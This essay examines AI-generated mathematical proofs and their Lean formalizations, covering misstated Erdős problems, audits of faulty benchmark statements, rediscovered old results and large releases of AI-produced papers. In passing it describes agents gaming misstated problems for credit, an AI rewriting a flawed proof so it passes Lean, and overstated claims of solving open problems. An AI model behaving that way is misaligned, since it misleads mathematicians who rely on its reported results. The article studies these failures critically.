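Buzzard wanted somebody who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the statement was correct before anyone got too excited. Bloom replied that the proof was correct and answered a question that Erdős had asked in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. But he pointed out that the original paper, *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdös and colleagues, 1996), had posed the harder version, which the AI's solution did not appear to address. Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 and miswritten it, though Bloom called this pure speculation. He added that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which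 is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

The participants in Nguyễn's thread also disagreed about how impressive the result was. Bloom put it on a par with competition problems. He doubted many people had tried the problem in the 30 years it had been open, and said he had not tried it himself before listing it. Another participant replied that solving problems nobody has bothered with is one of AI's biggest advantages. Joseph Myers observed that problems don't divide cleanly into "solved" and "unsolved", and that a problem as literally worded is sometimes much easier than the one intended.

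The announcement was true but misleading. Aristotle had solved a question that Erdős published, but the number 124 also referred to the harder question. Noticing this required knowing the 1996 paper, because comparing the Lean code with the sentence Erdős published in 1997 would not have revealed it. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures page, *Erdős Problem 124*, now lists the two versions as separate theorems and credits the solution of the easier one to Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on it.

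### Erdős #728: settling the reading first

Erdős wrote some of his problems ambiguously. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each one when he compiled his list. Problem 728 was still vague in January 2026, when an AI system solved it. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how that happened and gives a readable version of the proof.

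The problem is to find how large a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. For example, a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6 works, because 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440, and a + b − n is 2. Without further conditions, the problem has trivial answers, because if b equals n, the two products are the same and a + b − n is just a, which can be as large as you like. An interesting version has to exclude such cases, for example by keeping a and b below some fixed fraction of n.

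On 4 January, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that settled one reading of the problem. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an argument in ordinary language, and Aristotle had turned it into Lean. Nobody was sure that Erdős had intended this reading. Members of the Erdős Problems forum discussed the wording and agreed to call the proof a partial result.

The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version the forum had identified as the real problem. It could, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof. Some people thought a human had supplied a key observation in between, but Barreto explained that this was a misunderstanding.

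The theorem is that, for any ε between 0 and 1/2, a + b − n can be close to any chosen multiple of log n for infinitely many n, with a and b both between εn and (1 − ε)n. In Sothanaphan's account, the proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The number of ways to choose k things from m + k must then divide the number of ways to choose m things from 2m.

You can check this for each prime p separately. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times p divides the second coefficient is the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. About half the digits of a typical m are large enough to force a carry, so there are usually plenty of carries. The argument could still fail if an unusually high power of p divides one of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k, but this is rare. A counting argument shows that for every large M, some m between M and 2M has enough carries and avoids these high powers for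 all relevant primes.

A forum member who had often found earlier solutions to problems whose solutions were credited to AI searched the literature and found none this time. Carl Pomerance, who had used similar methods in earlier work, then showed that his approach gives a very similar result. Tao wrote on Mastodon that the AI's solution was "in the spirit of the problem", as the forum had reconstructed it. He thought nobody had published a solution partly because the original wording was faulty.

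The forum decided which reading was intended after seeing a proof of one version but before anyone had proved the version it chose, so its members could not have picked the reading to suit the AI's result. The case supports having people fix the target in advance, but it also shows that they may not find an ambiguity until an agent has made a first attempt. An agent that reported the first proof as a full solution and moved on would have left the intended version unsolved.

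### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

Both Erdős problems use only whole numbers, sums, powers and factorials, so a mathematician can read the Lean version in a few minutes. In other areas, the statement depends on definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet have, and any of them could contain a mistake.

The classification of finite simple groups is an extreme case. The theorem lists the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups, as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof in October 2026. The statement is in Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code. According to Xena, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from that library. About 5,600 of these affect the theorem's meaning, because they contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups.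 Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

Buzzard considers a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If somebody had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the list would probably be missing a real simple group, and the theorem would be false, so the kernel would reject every attempted proof.

This does not protect against definitions that are too broad. If the definition of one of the infinite families included groups that do not belong there, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, and the computer would still accept the proof. A long proof that closely follows the published one makes this mistake less likely, because the known argument works group by group, but a person still needs to check the definitions.

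An open problem has no known proof to help confirm that its formal statement is right. The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, concerns which features of a geometric shape come from algebraic equations. A proposed Lean statement of it for Formal Conjectures relied on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib when Buzzard wrote about it in November. An agent could spend weeks on a conjecture like this before anyone noticed a wrong definition, and a quick success would be a reason to suspect one.

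The Lean code released with a paper also may not prove the paper's main theorem. OpenAI's October release included 290 results with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is not the conjecture but Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were finished.

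### How often are statements wrong?

An audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues gives some idea of how common misstatements are. The team ran automatic checkers over five benchmarks and their variants, which made up 13 collections with about 10,000 problems in total. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they certified a fault, for example by finding numbers that make a supposed theorem false or by showing that its hypotheses contradict each other.

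The true error rate could be well above or below 4%, the figure from dividing 398 by 10,000. Several of the collections are copies or subsets of the same benchmark, so one bad statement can count more than once. The 398 also include unsound axioms, which are a fault in the file and not necessarily a mistake in the statement. On the other hand, the checkers cannot detect when a true, provable statement differs from the original problem. Some of the other warnings are false alarms and some are real mistakes.

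The mistakes come from different stages of the work:

- In ProofNet, a collection of university exercises, one problem about vector spaces leaves out the condition that the space has finite dimension. The original exercise includes it, and the result depends on it.
- A problem in CombiBench, on combinatorics, required that no number smaller than N be a period of a certain sequence. The smaller numbers included 0, and every sequence trivially repeats with period 0. No sequence could meet the condition, so a prover could derive any conclusion at all.
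- A problem in ProverBench was wrong before anyone translated it. It asks for the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. Substituting u = y − 2x turns this into u² − 3x² = 1, whose solutions come from u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The problem has x and u the wrong way round.

Mistakes in formal statements can lower a prover's score as well as raise it, because some make the statement false and therefore impossible to prove. An agent that may also try to disprove statements can succeed on both kinds of faulty statement.

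Error rates can be much higher when AI translates a whole book. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes the reactions of Lean users. Jack McCarthy looked at one book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had been formalized, and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in the algebraic geometry book, the system had managed the parts that were already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. These comments cover individual books rather than all 26, but they include cases where AI checkers had approved statements that specialists rejected as soon as they read them.

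### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the difficulty goes beyond the weaknesses of current systems. In their example, a textbook gives a harmless-looking definition of a number r. Let p be a polynomial with whole-number coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, x_k. Let N be the smallest natural number n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k, and let r = 1/(N + 1). The book then states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

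The algebra is trivial, but the remark depends on N existing. If the equation has a solution for every n, then N and r are undefined, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark. To know whether to refuse, the translator has to find out whether N exists.

No computer program can do this for every polynomial, because polynomial equations can encode computer programs. For any program, there is a polynomial with nine unknowns whose equation has a solution for a given n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.

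This is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem in general. Even a machine that could answer every halting question could not always settle this one. It could check n = 0, n = 1 and so on, but if the program stopped each time, the machine could never rule out a later input on which the program runs forever.

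Bastounis and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of limits a computation needs. The halting problem needs one. To decide whether a given program stops, a computation can start with the guess "it never stops" and change its answer if the program does stop. The guess is eventually right, though the computation may never be able to confirm this. The question about N needs two nested limits. They construct versions that need three, four, or any finite number of limits by defining N with longer chains of "for every number there is a number such that…". A translator that always responded, either with a faithful translation or with a justified refusal, would have to solve all these versions. This is what they mean by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

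This example is easy to mistranslate into Lean. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so N does not exist. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

The theorem is correct, but it has less bearing on practice than the slogan suggests. It concerns a translator that must give a definite response to every possible text. Similarly, no program can decide for every program whether it halts, yet programmers often prove that a particular one does. The theorem doesn't apply to a translator that can reply "I can't tell whether N exists". Nor does it apply to one that writes the assumption into the Lean statement ("if N exists, then…"), as long as readers accept this as a fair rendering of the text. The argument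 also isn't specific to AI. Human translators have built Mathlib even though they can't decide for every polynomial whether N exists.

Tao's exponent, the missing condition in ProofNet and the Meta textbooks are better evidence about real translations. In those cases the right translation existed and people could recognise it, but the AI system or the person reviewing its work missed the mistake.

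### The Navier–Stokes proof

Bastounis and colleagues also examined whether OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations follows the paper it accompanies. OpenAI published both in September 2026, and the paper shows that solutions of the equations can break down. In OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, agents found the argument after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it.

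In at least two places, the formal statement does not match what was meant. One is a lemma about an equation on a torus. The paper's version bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of the function on the other side of the equation. The Lean version is weaker because it requires m + 5. Both proofs sum an infinite series over frequencies, but the Lean proof uses a series that shrinks faster, which requires the extra derivative.

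The other difference is in an argument that two solutions must be identical. The paper bounds a term involving the pressure by a measure of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place, and it comes from a different chain of inequalities. Neither bound clearly implies the other.

This happened because the agent only had to produce a proof that Lean would accept. Bastounis and colleagues show the same thing on a small scale. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Anyone who took the Lean code as a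 check of the original argument would have wrongly concluded that the argument was correct.

They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They think OpenAI's paper still needs the same peer review as any other, though they do not claim that it contains a mistake.

That distinction resolves most of the worry about relying on such results. Both differences are in intermediate steps. Once the kernel has accepted the proof, neither these differences nor errors in the prose can make a correctly stated formal theorem false.

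The final statement needs careful reading too. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository claims that solutions break down for some smooth starting conditions and some smooth outside force, both in unbounded space and in a periodic box. The two cases match two of the official alternatives for the Millennium Prize problem. Someone who hears only that solutions can break down may assume this happens without an outside force, which is a stronger claim than the repository's.

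The paper matters more to people who want to learn from the proof. A mathematician who cites the lemma with m + 4 derivatives is relying on a statement that Lean has not verified, and a student may study an argument that nobody has checked. Anyone who values a proof mainly for the understanding it brings has reason to want the Lean code to follow the prose. AI may also help find where the two differ. When Bastounis and colleagues pointed GPT-6 Astra at each of the two passages, it found the discrepancy in under four minutes, though confirming it by hand was slow and delicate.

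### Why wrong statements collect among the solved ones

When the correctly stated problems on a list are very hard, a small proportion of misstated ones can account for a large share of the apparent successes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 400 open problems are misstated. A missing condition or a stray zero often makes a statement easy to prove or disprove, so an agent settles 12 of the 20. It settles only 11 of the other 380, because those are real research problems. Lean accepts all 23 proofs, but 12 of them (52%) don't resolve the intended problem, even though only 5% of the problems were misstated.

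The next table varies the numbers. If reviewers remove 15 of the 20 bad statements beforehand, the share of wrong answers falls to about a fifth. The share also falls if the agent becomes much better at the real problems, even if it settles every misstated one.

| Invented case | Misstated problems settled | Sound problems settled | Share answering the wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 12 of 20 | 11 of 380 | 52% |
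| Reviewers first remove 15 misstated problems | 3 of 5 | 11 of 380 | 21% |
| Much stronger agent, original list | 20 of 20 | 190 of 380 | 10% |

The problem is therefore worst on lists of hard open questions, where agents rarely succeed and each success attracts attention. Even an honest agent can cause it by trying every problem and reporting what Lean accepts. If the agent can also choose which problems to work on, and is rewarded for each one it settles, it will tend to put more effort into problems with faulty formal statements. Checking every success by hand is feasible while there are 23 of them, but becomes much harder when agents produce hundreds of results a month.

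### Vetted statements, test lemmas and Palomar

The most direct remedy is to vet statements before giving them to agents, as the Formal Conjectures collection does on a large scale. Automatic checkers can do some of this vetting with little effort. Ammanamanchi and colleagues built checkers that look for risky expressions, such as a division or a subtraction of natural numbers. The checkers then try to prove that the divisor isn't zero, or that the result of the subtraction can't go below zero, and raise a warning only if they fail. A test for division by zero would not have caught the mistake in Tao's exponent, where dividing by 2 dropped the remainder. None of these tests would have helped with Erdős #124 either, because the easier version was a sensible statement.

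Test lemmas can help check definitions. Google DeepMind's page for #124 defines the set of sums of distinct powers once and uses it in several theorems. One is Pomerance's older observation that if every large number is such a sum, then the fractions 1/(d − 1) for the bases d must add up to at least 1. Another is Melfi's construction of infinitely many bases that produce every large number even though their fractions add up to very little. If the definition were wrong, one of these known results would probably fail. These tests depend on the known results available, and a definition newly invented for a new problem may not have any.

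Palomar, a public registry that opened in August 2026, is for results that already have a proof. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, compares it to a preprint server for Lean. Each entry points to a fixed version of a code repository containing a short challenge file that states the results in readable Lean, a solution of any length, and a description in ordinary language. Comparator tests whether the solution proves exactly what is in the challenge file. A language model then judges whether the description matches the challenge file. Tao, who serves on the registry's scientific advisory board, stresses that this falls well short of peer review.

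The format would help with the 38 OpenAI results. If the description of the Lech paper claimed the full conjecture but the challenge file contained only Corollary 5.4, the language model should detect the mismatch. An accurate description would tell readers that the code proves the corollary. But the second test depends on an AI's judgment of meaning, and that kind of judgment failed with Meta's textbooks. The registry reduces this risk by keeping the challenge file short enough for a person to read.

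A file can be short only when Mathlib already has the definitions it needs. The statement of the Hodge conjecture would take a few lines, but they would depend on 10,000 lines of other code that nobody has vetted. This suggests letting an agent choose its own questions as long as it can state each one in a page of Lean using only Mathlib's definitions, which a mathematician could read in minutes. The agent could still use new definitions inside its proofs, but a reviewer would first have to check any that appeared in the final statement.

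## Is a checked result new, and is it worth having?

An agent can prove exactly the theorem it meant to prove and still add nothing, because somebody published it decades ago or nobody has a use for it. Lean checks for neither problem. A mix-up in October 2025, which began with a modest and useful piece of work, shows how easily people can mistake an old result for a new one.

### Ten problems "listed as open"

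Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's website when he saw problem 339, which looked too easy to still be open. He typed it into ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* (2026), he then contacted Mark Sellke, who had taken leave from an academic post to work for OpenAI. They used the model to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to about ten others.

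Sellke announced this in a post that accurately described ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Finding a solution can mean working one out or looking one up, but Weil's wording could only mean that GPT-5 had worked them out.

Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published solutions that he did not know about, which is why his site still listed the problems as open. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the claim embarrassing. Weil's post was taken down, and OpenAI employees who had spread it apologised.

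Bloom added that the model's ability to search the literature was impressive enough without exaggeration. Sawhney and Sellke argue for such searches in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). Erdős's problems are scattered across many sources, and mathematicians had spent considerable effort on some that were already solved. At the end of that October, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open.

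A proof checker could not have caught Weil's mistake. If GPT-5 had also translated the ten published solutions faithfully into Lean, the kernel would have accepted them all, and comparator would have confirmed that each proved the right statement. The false part of the claim was that the problems were "previously unsolved". That depends on what people had already written, which a proof term does not record.

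A library of formal proofs helps a little, since searching Mathlib shows whether a theorem is already there. But people have formalized only a tiny part of the research literature. A tool called PriorProof searches a dated collection of formal proofs for the techniques a proof uses. *From Solvers to Research* points out that finding no match does not certify that a result is new.

### Old answers in unexpected places

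People who were trying to be careful made the same mistake. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a solution to problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a language model. He believed it was the first time a model had resolved an open Erdős problem by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) quotes Barreto's reply, in which he asked everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature and admitted that this was the second time it had happened to him.

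A Google DeepMind agent found a simple counterexample for Problem 397 in December 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, the system that also formalized #728, then found the same counterexample independently, this time with a proof in Lean. The result was correct and missing from Bloom's website, but somebody later recognised the problem as a variant of problem 3 on the first day of a 2012 contest that China used to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

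Experts can also overlook their own work. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set AI systems a challenge called First Proof. They used lemmas they had proved but not yet published, so that no model could look up the answers. One of them, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, had forgotten that a partial proof of his problem was once on his personal website, and contestants soon found it in an internet archive.

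### From 700 open problems to four new answers

Aletheia, the agent that found the counterexample to #397, is built on Google's Gemini Deep Think. It works in ordinary language, and a second component checks its answers for mistakes. In the first week of December 2025, its developers ran it on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. Partly on Tao's advice, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) published the results of the whole run, not just the successes, in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*.

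| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 |
| Aletheia's checker thought the answer might be correct | 212 |
| Human graders could reach a clear verdict | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 (31.5% of the 200) |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 (6.5% of the 200) |
| Apparently new, at least in part | 4 |

The graders found fundamental flaws in 137 of the 200 answers. A perfect proof checker would have removed these and left the other 63. About one in five of the remaining answers addressed the intended question, and only four added anything to the literature.

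The other 50 technically correct answers were valid arguments, but they did not address the intended problems. In most of them, Aletheia had misinterpreted the terminology. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but nobody had given Aletheia those explanations. For example, it mixed up "strong" and "weak" completeness, which are both legitimate notions but mean different things. In other cases the website or Erdős himself had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. Erdős's own paper misstated problem 75, so Aletheia solved a nontrivial problem that was not the one he had meant.

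For five of the 13 problems that remained, Aletheia found a solution already in print. For four more, including #397, it worked out an answer by itself that people later found in the literature. One of these answers had appeared as a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have realised that they had solved an Erdős problem. That leaves two complete solutions and two partial ones.

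The number of apparently new results fell from a peak of nine to five in the first public version of the paper, then to four after readers responded. Each time, the number fell because someone found an older source, not because of a mathematical error. Feng and colleagues found the literature search the longest and hardest part of the project, harder than checking the proofs. They think it plausible that people had already found even the remaining four and had not bothered to publish them.

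The team also raises the possibility of "subconscious plagiarism": a model may have been trained on a solution, or on something derived from it, and may later reproduce it without identifying the source. They searched Aletheia's reasoning logs for signs of copying in the four rediscovered solutions and found none, but the logs would not show what the model had learned in training.

Problem 654 is an example of how small a new result can be. The question is whether, given n points in the plane with no four on a circle, one of them must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia's counterexample puts half the points on the vertical axis, at heights such as 3¹⁰, −3¹⁰, 3¹¹ and −3¹¹, and half on the horizontal axis, at powers of 2 and their negatives. From any point on one axis, the points on the other axis come in pairs at equal distances, so those n/2 points give only about n/4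 different distances. No point therefore has more than about 3n/4 different distances in total.

Also, no four of the points lie on a circle. A circle meets each axis at most twice, so it would have to pass through two points of each kind. By a theorem from school geometry, the product of the two vertical coordinates would then equal the product of the two horizontal ones. Ignoring signs, a power of 3 would equal a power of 2, which is impossible. This neat argument relies on putting half the points on a single line, but elsewhere Erdős had asked the question with the extra condition that no three points lie on a line. Aletheia also tried that version and got it wrong.

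The team thinks most highly of problem 1051, which concerns increasing sequences of whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on that grow at least about as fast as repeated squaring. The question is whether the sum of all the fractions 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) is always irrational, and Aletheia proved that it is. If the sum were a fraction with denominator q, then multiplying the remainder of the sum, from the nth term onward, by q and by the product of a₁ through aₙ would give a positive whole number. That number would be at least 1, so the remainder could not be too small. Aletheia showed that this would force the sequence to grow at a steady rate, roughly like L raised to the power 2ⁿ for some L above 1. The remainder would then shrink like L to the power −3 × 2ⁿ while the product of a₁ through aₙ grew only like L to the power 2 × 2ⁿ, so for large n the positive whole number would have to be far below 1, which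 is impossible.

Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first version of this proof. Four accepted it, but the fifth objected that the proof appealed to "standard" theorems at an important point, and the five never agreed. Barreto has since formalized the solution in Lean, which removes that kind of doubt. The formalization does not show how interesting the theorem is. Feng and colleagues call it slightly non-trivial and of mild interest, and they judge that none of the four new results would make a research paper by itself. People and AI together later developed this one into a paper.

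### The unit distance conjecture

A few months later, on 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, an Erdős problem that nobody could dismiss as a leftover. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in the plane, at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs are exactly one unit apart. Here o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows, so the number of pairs should grow only very slightly faster than n. OpenAI's internal model constructed sets of points with substantially more pairs.

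The construction came from algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a streamlined version. Gowers, one of the nine, said he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, without hesitation. They judged the ordinary-language proof, before there was a Lean version.

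Later work by other mathematicians is better evidence of the result's worth than praise. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians improved the result substantially within weeks. Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of the sum-product conjecture, another of Erdős's long-standing questions. The conjecture says roughly that a set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products. Bloom's group found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than expected. The conjecture remains open for whole numbers.

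The agent did not choose this problem. It was famous, and OpenAI had good reason to care about it. The case shows that an AI proof can be new and important, but it gives little evidence about whether an agent could have chosen the problem.

### What Tao's wiki counts

Tao set up a community wiki to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. By September 2026 the page said it was no longer updated, and its latest data are from 30 June. *From Solvers to Research*, which Tao co-authored, extracts these counts.

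| Contribution | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI with little human help, no comparable literature found | 57 |
| AI with little human help, comparable literature found afterward | 24 |
| AI with little human help, building on literature already known | 37 |
| People and AI together | 116 |
| AI search for earlier literature | 77 |
| Formalization | 184 |
| Rewriting | 9 |
| Computation | 3 |

The 57 entries in the first row include partial, incorrect and unverified answers, so they are not all problems solved by AI. A problem can also appear in several rows, volunteers decide what the table includes, and nobody recorded how many problems AI systems tried and failed to solve.

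The first two rows together are still informative. They cover cases in which an AI worked largely alone and nobody knew of comparable literature when it started. People later found such literature in about three out of ten cases. That proportion could rise, because an entry moves from the first row to the second whenever someone finds comparable earlier literature.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), an August survey of such claims in preprints, is similarly cautious. It presents its list, which overlaps a good deal with Bloom's website, as evidence about what kinds of problems people claim to have solved with AI, not as a count of solved problems.

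### OpenAI's October release

Counting became harder on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published hundreds of results at once. Sources describe the release as 722 papers, 372 results or 377 results. OpenAI sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 families of related results, because one result can take up several manuscripts, such as a main paper, a supporting argument, a list of consequences and an alternative proof. The figure of 377 is a slightly different count of the results. It comes from Quanta Magazine, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) repeats it. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, leaving 719.

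The results took little effort per problem. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI selected and combined outputs from about 4,000 problems, so dividing 372 by 4,000 does not give a success rate.

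Liu reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that about half of the manuscripts were unverified when OpenAI released them. OpenAI withdrew three within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One of the three, on algebraic geometry, contained a sign error, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases repairing a proof and in others correcting a statement or spelling out an assumption.

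More mistakes probably remain. Liu and his colleagues built OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes possible errors in a written proof and another tests whether they are real. It found mistakes in each of the 11 OpenAI preprints they tried it on. Mistakes in a paper range from slips to fatal gaps, so the theorems may still be true. But readers of the written proofs have to be careful, and a complete Lean proof would help them a great deal.

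Some of the results would be milestones if they hold up. One family rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function and its relatives, the L-functions, with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis puts all the important zeros at exactly 1/2. The weaker theorem would have been astonishing in September, but Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis came out about six weeks after the release, so it had very little time to matter in its own right. An agent that chooses problems has to guess what other agents are about to solve, because a stronger result can soon supersede its own.

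Disputes over credit also arise when every proof is valid, because Lean can list every theorem a proof uses but cannot identify whose ideas the author borrowed. On 1 August, OpenAI released ten results by its model Astra, all with Lean proofs. One showed that there is a non-sofic group, which is a group whose multiplication cannot be approximated well by finite permutations. According to Scientific American, Francesco Fournier-Facio, who works in this area, complained that the company's announcement left out two earlier papers that had brought the problem within reach, though he thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit them in the paper itself. Liu adds that researchers in the field said key ideas may have come from their unpublished work.

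### A proof of 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is important by any standard, and the proof was certainly new. The Lean community's checks left no reasonable doubt that the proof is correct. But people disagree about how much mathematicians gained on 20 November 2026.

Alpöge released the Lean code with a short note but no readable paper. He explained that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years.

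The code does provide certainty. Many published theorems begin by assuming the hypothesis, and anyone can now use them without that assumption. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of several people whose reactions Torres collects, regards a Lean certificate as the strongest check available. But he doubts that so much code will satisfy mathematicians, and he thinks it could be years before anyone extracts its main ideas. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

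This is unusual, because mathematicians normally accept a major proof after some of them have understood it and can explain why it works and where else the method might apply. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If so, specialists may find a good deal in it that they could use elsewhere.

Tao suggested a scale of how "digested" a proof is, based on three AI-assisted results from the same day. The most digested was a human-readable proof that solutions of the Euler equations for fluids can break down. Next came a readable but incomplete proof for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force. The least digested was the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean. The scale doesn't measure validity, and in this case people had the most reason to believe the Riemann proof.

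The same day, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Readers could follow this proof but not rely on it, the opposite of their situation with the other, much longer proof.

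A shorter version of the machine proof, with 76,000 lines of Lean, appeared on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks confirmed both versions. The new version is less than 0.5% as long as the original, which suggests that most of the original was not essential to the argument. Specialists could realistically start to read a development of this size, though the code is still not an explanation.

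This weakens the medallists' objection somewhat, at least in this case. They worry that agents produce proofs faster than people can absorb them, but here the proof became more than 200 times shorter within five days of the first version. An unreadable proof may be only a first draft. If agents can also be made to write good explanations, people might understand a result within months of its proof instead of years. But few other results will get this much attention, and a routine theorem that nobody understands has little value beyond being true.

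### What agents work on when they can choose

All these problems came from people. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (Gyevnár and DeDeo, 2026) examines what agents do with more freedom, using the histories of nine large Lean projects by human teams. At each point in a project's history, Gyevnár and DeDeo gave an AI agent the files and asked it only to "take the next step". They then compared its changes with what the human team had done next.

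| | People | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed items that contained a `sorry` | 19% | 92% | 80% | 59% |
| Edits unconnected to others in the same step | 38% | 77% | 69% | 82% |
| Typical size of a change, in characters | 20 | 150 | 84 | 103 |
| Items removed in total | 4,913 | 408 | 618 | 57 |

The agents mostly found and filled gaps that somebody had already marked with `sorry`. People often leave these gaps on purpose, because the lemma is routine or because they have not decided how the argument should go. They spend their time making small changes to several connected definitions, lemmas and theorems, and they discard a lot. Discarding a lemma usually means that someone has found a better way to organise the proof, and the agents almost never discarded one.

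The agents also tended to work close to the basic facts or the final theorem and to avoid the intermediate lemmas, which depend on one another. Human teams were more willing to work on those lemmas.

Another comparison used a language model to measure how surprising each piece of code was. The agents were less likely than people to work on items with surprising statements. They tended to work on surprising proofs, but their edits made those proofs less surprising. Human edits barely changed the overall level of surprise.

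None of this shows that the agents chose badly. Filling marked gaps is useful, and when the instruction is as vague as "take the next step", a `sorry` is the clearest sign of unfinished work. People and agents may complement each other if one side plans and the other does the routine proofs. The three models are also well behind the best ones available by the end of 2026. But an agent with a broad mandate has to choose new questions, and one that avoids unusual statements and waits for someone to mark the gaps seems unlikely to choose them well.

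### What the flood did to the Erdős community

Bloom hoped that his website would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones. Progress was slow at first. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved", some because people had tracked down old proofs. Bloom then added a comments section, and a community formed around it. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company, posted some progress on problem 1102 that November. Tao thought he had found a flaw in it, but van Doorn convinced him that he hadn't.

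AI let many more people contribute, including some who could not judge their own contributions. Price, who left university before finishing his degree, told Quanta Magazine that he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets from language models. Barreto helped him find mathematicians who could. In May 2026, Price and Barreto published a solution of problem 1196 with Tao and other leading mathematicians.

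Other people skip that step. Bloom describes papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI found the proof, checked it and wrote it up. He says no human has read them or ever will.

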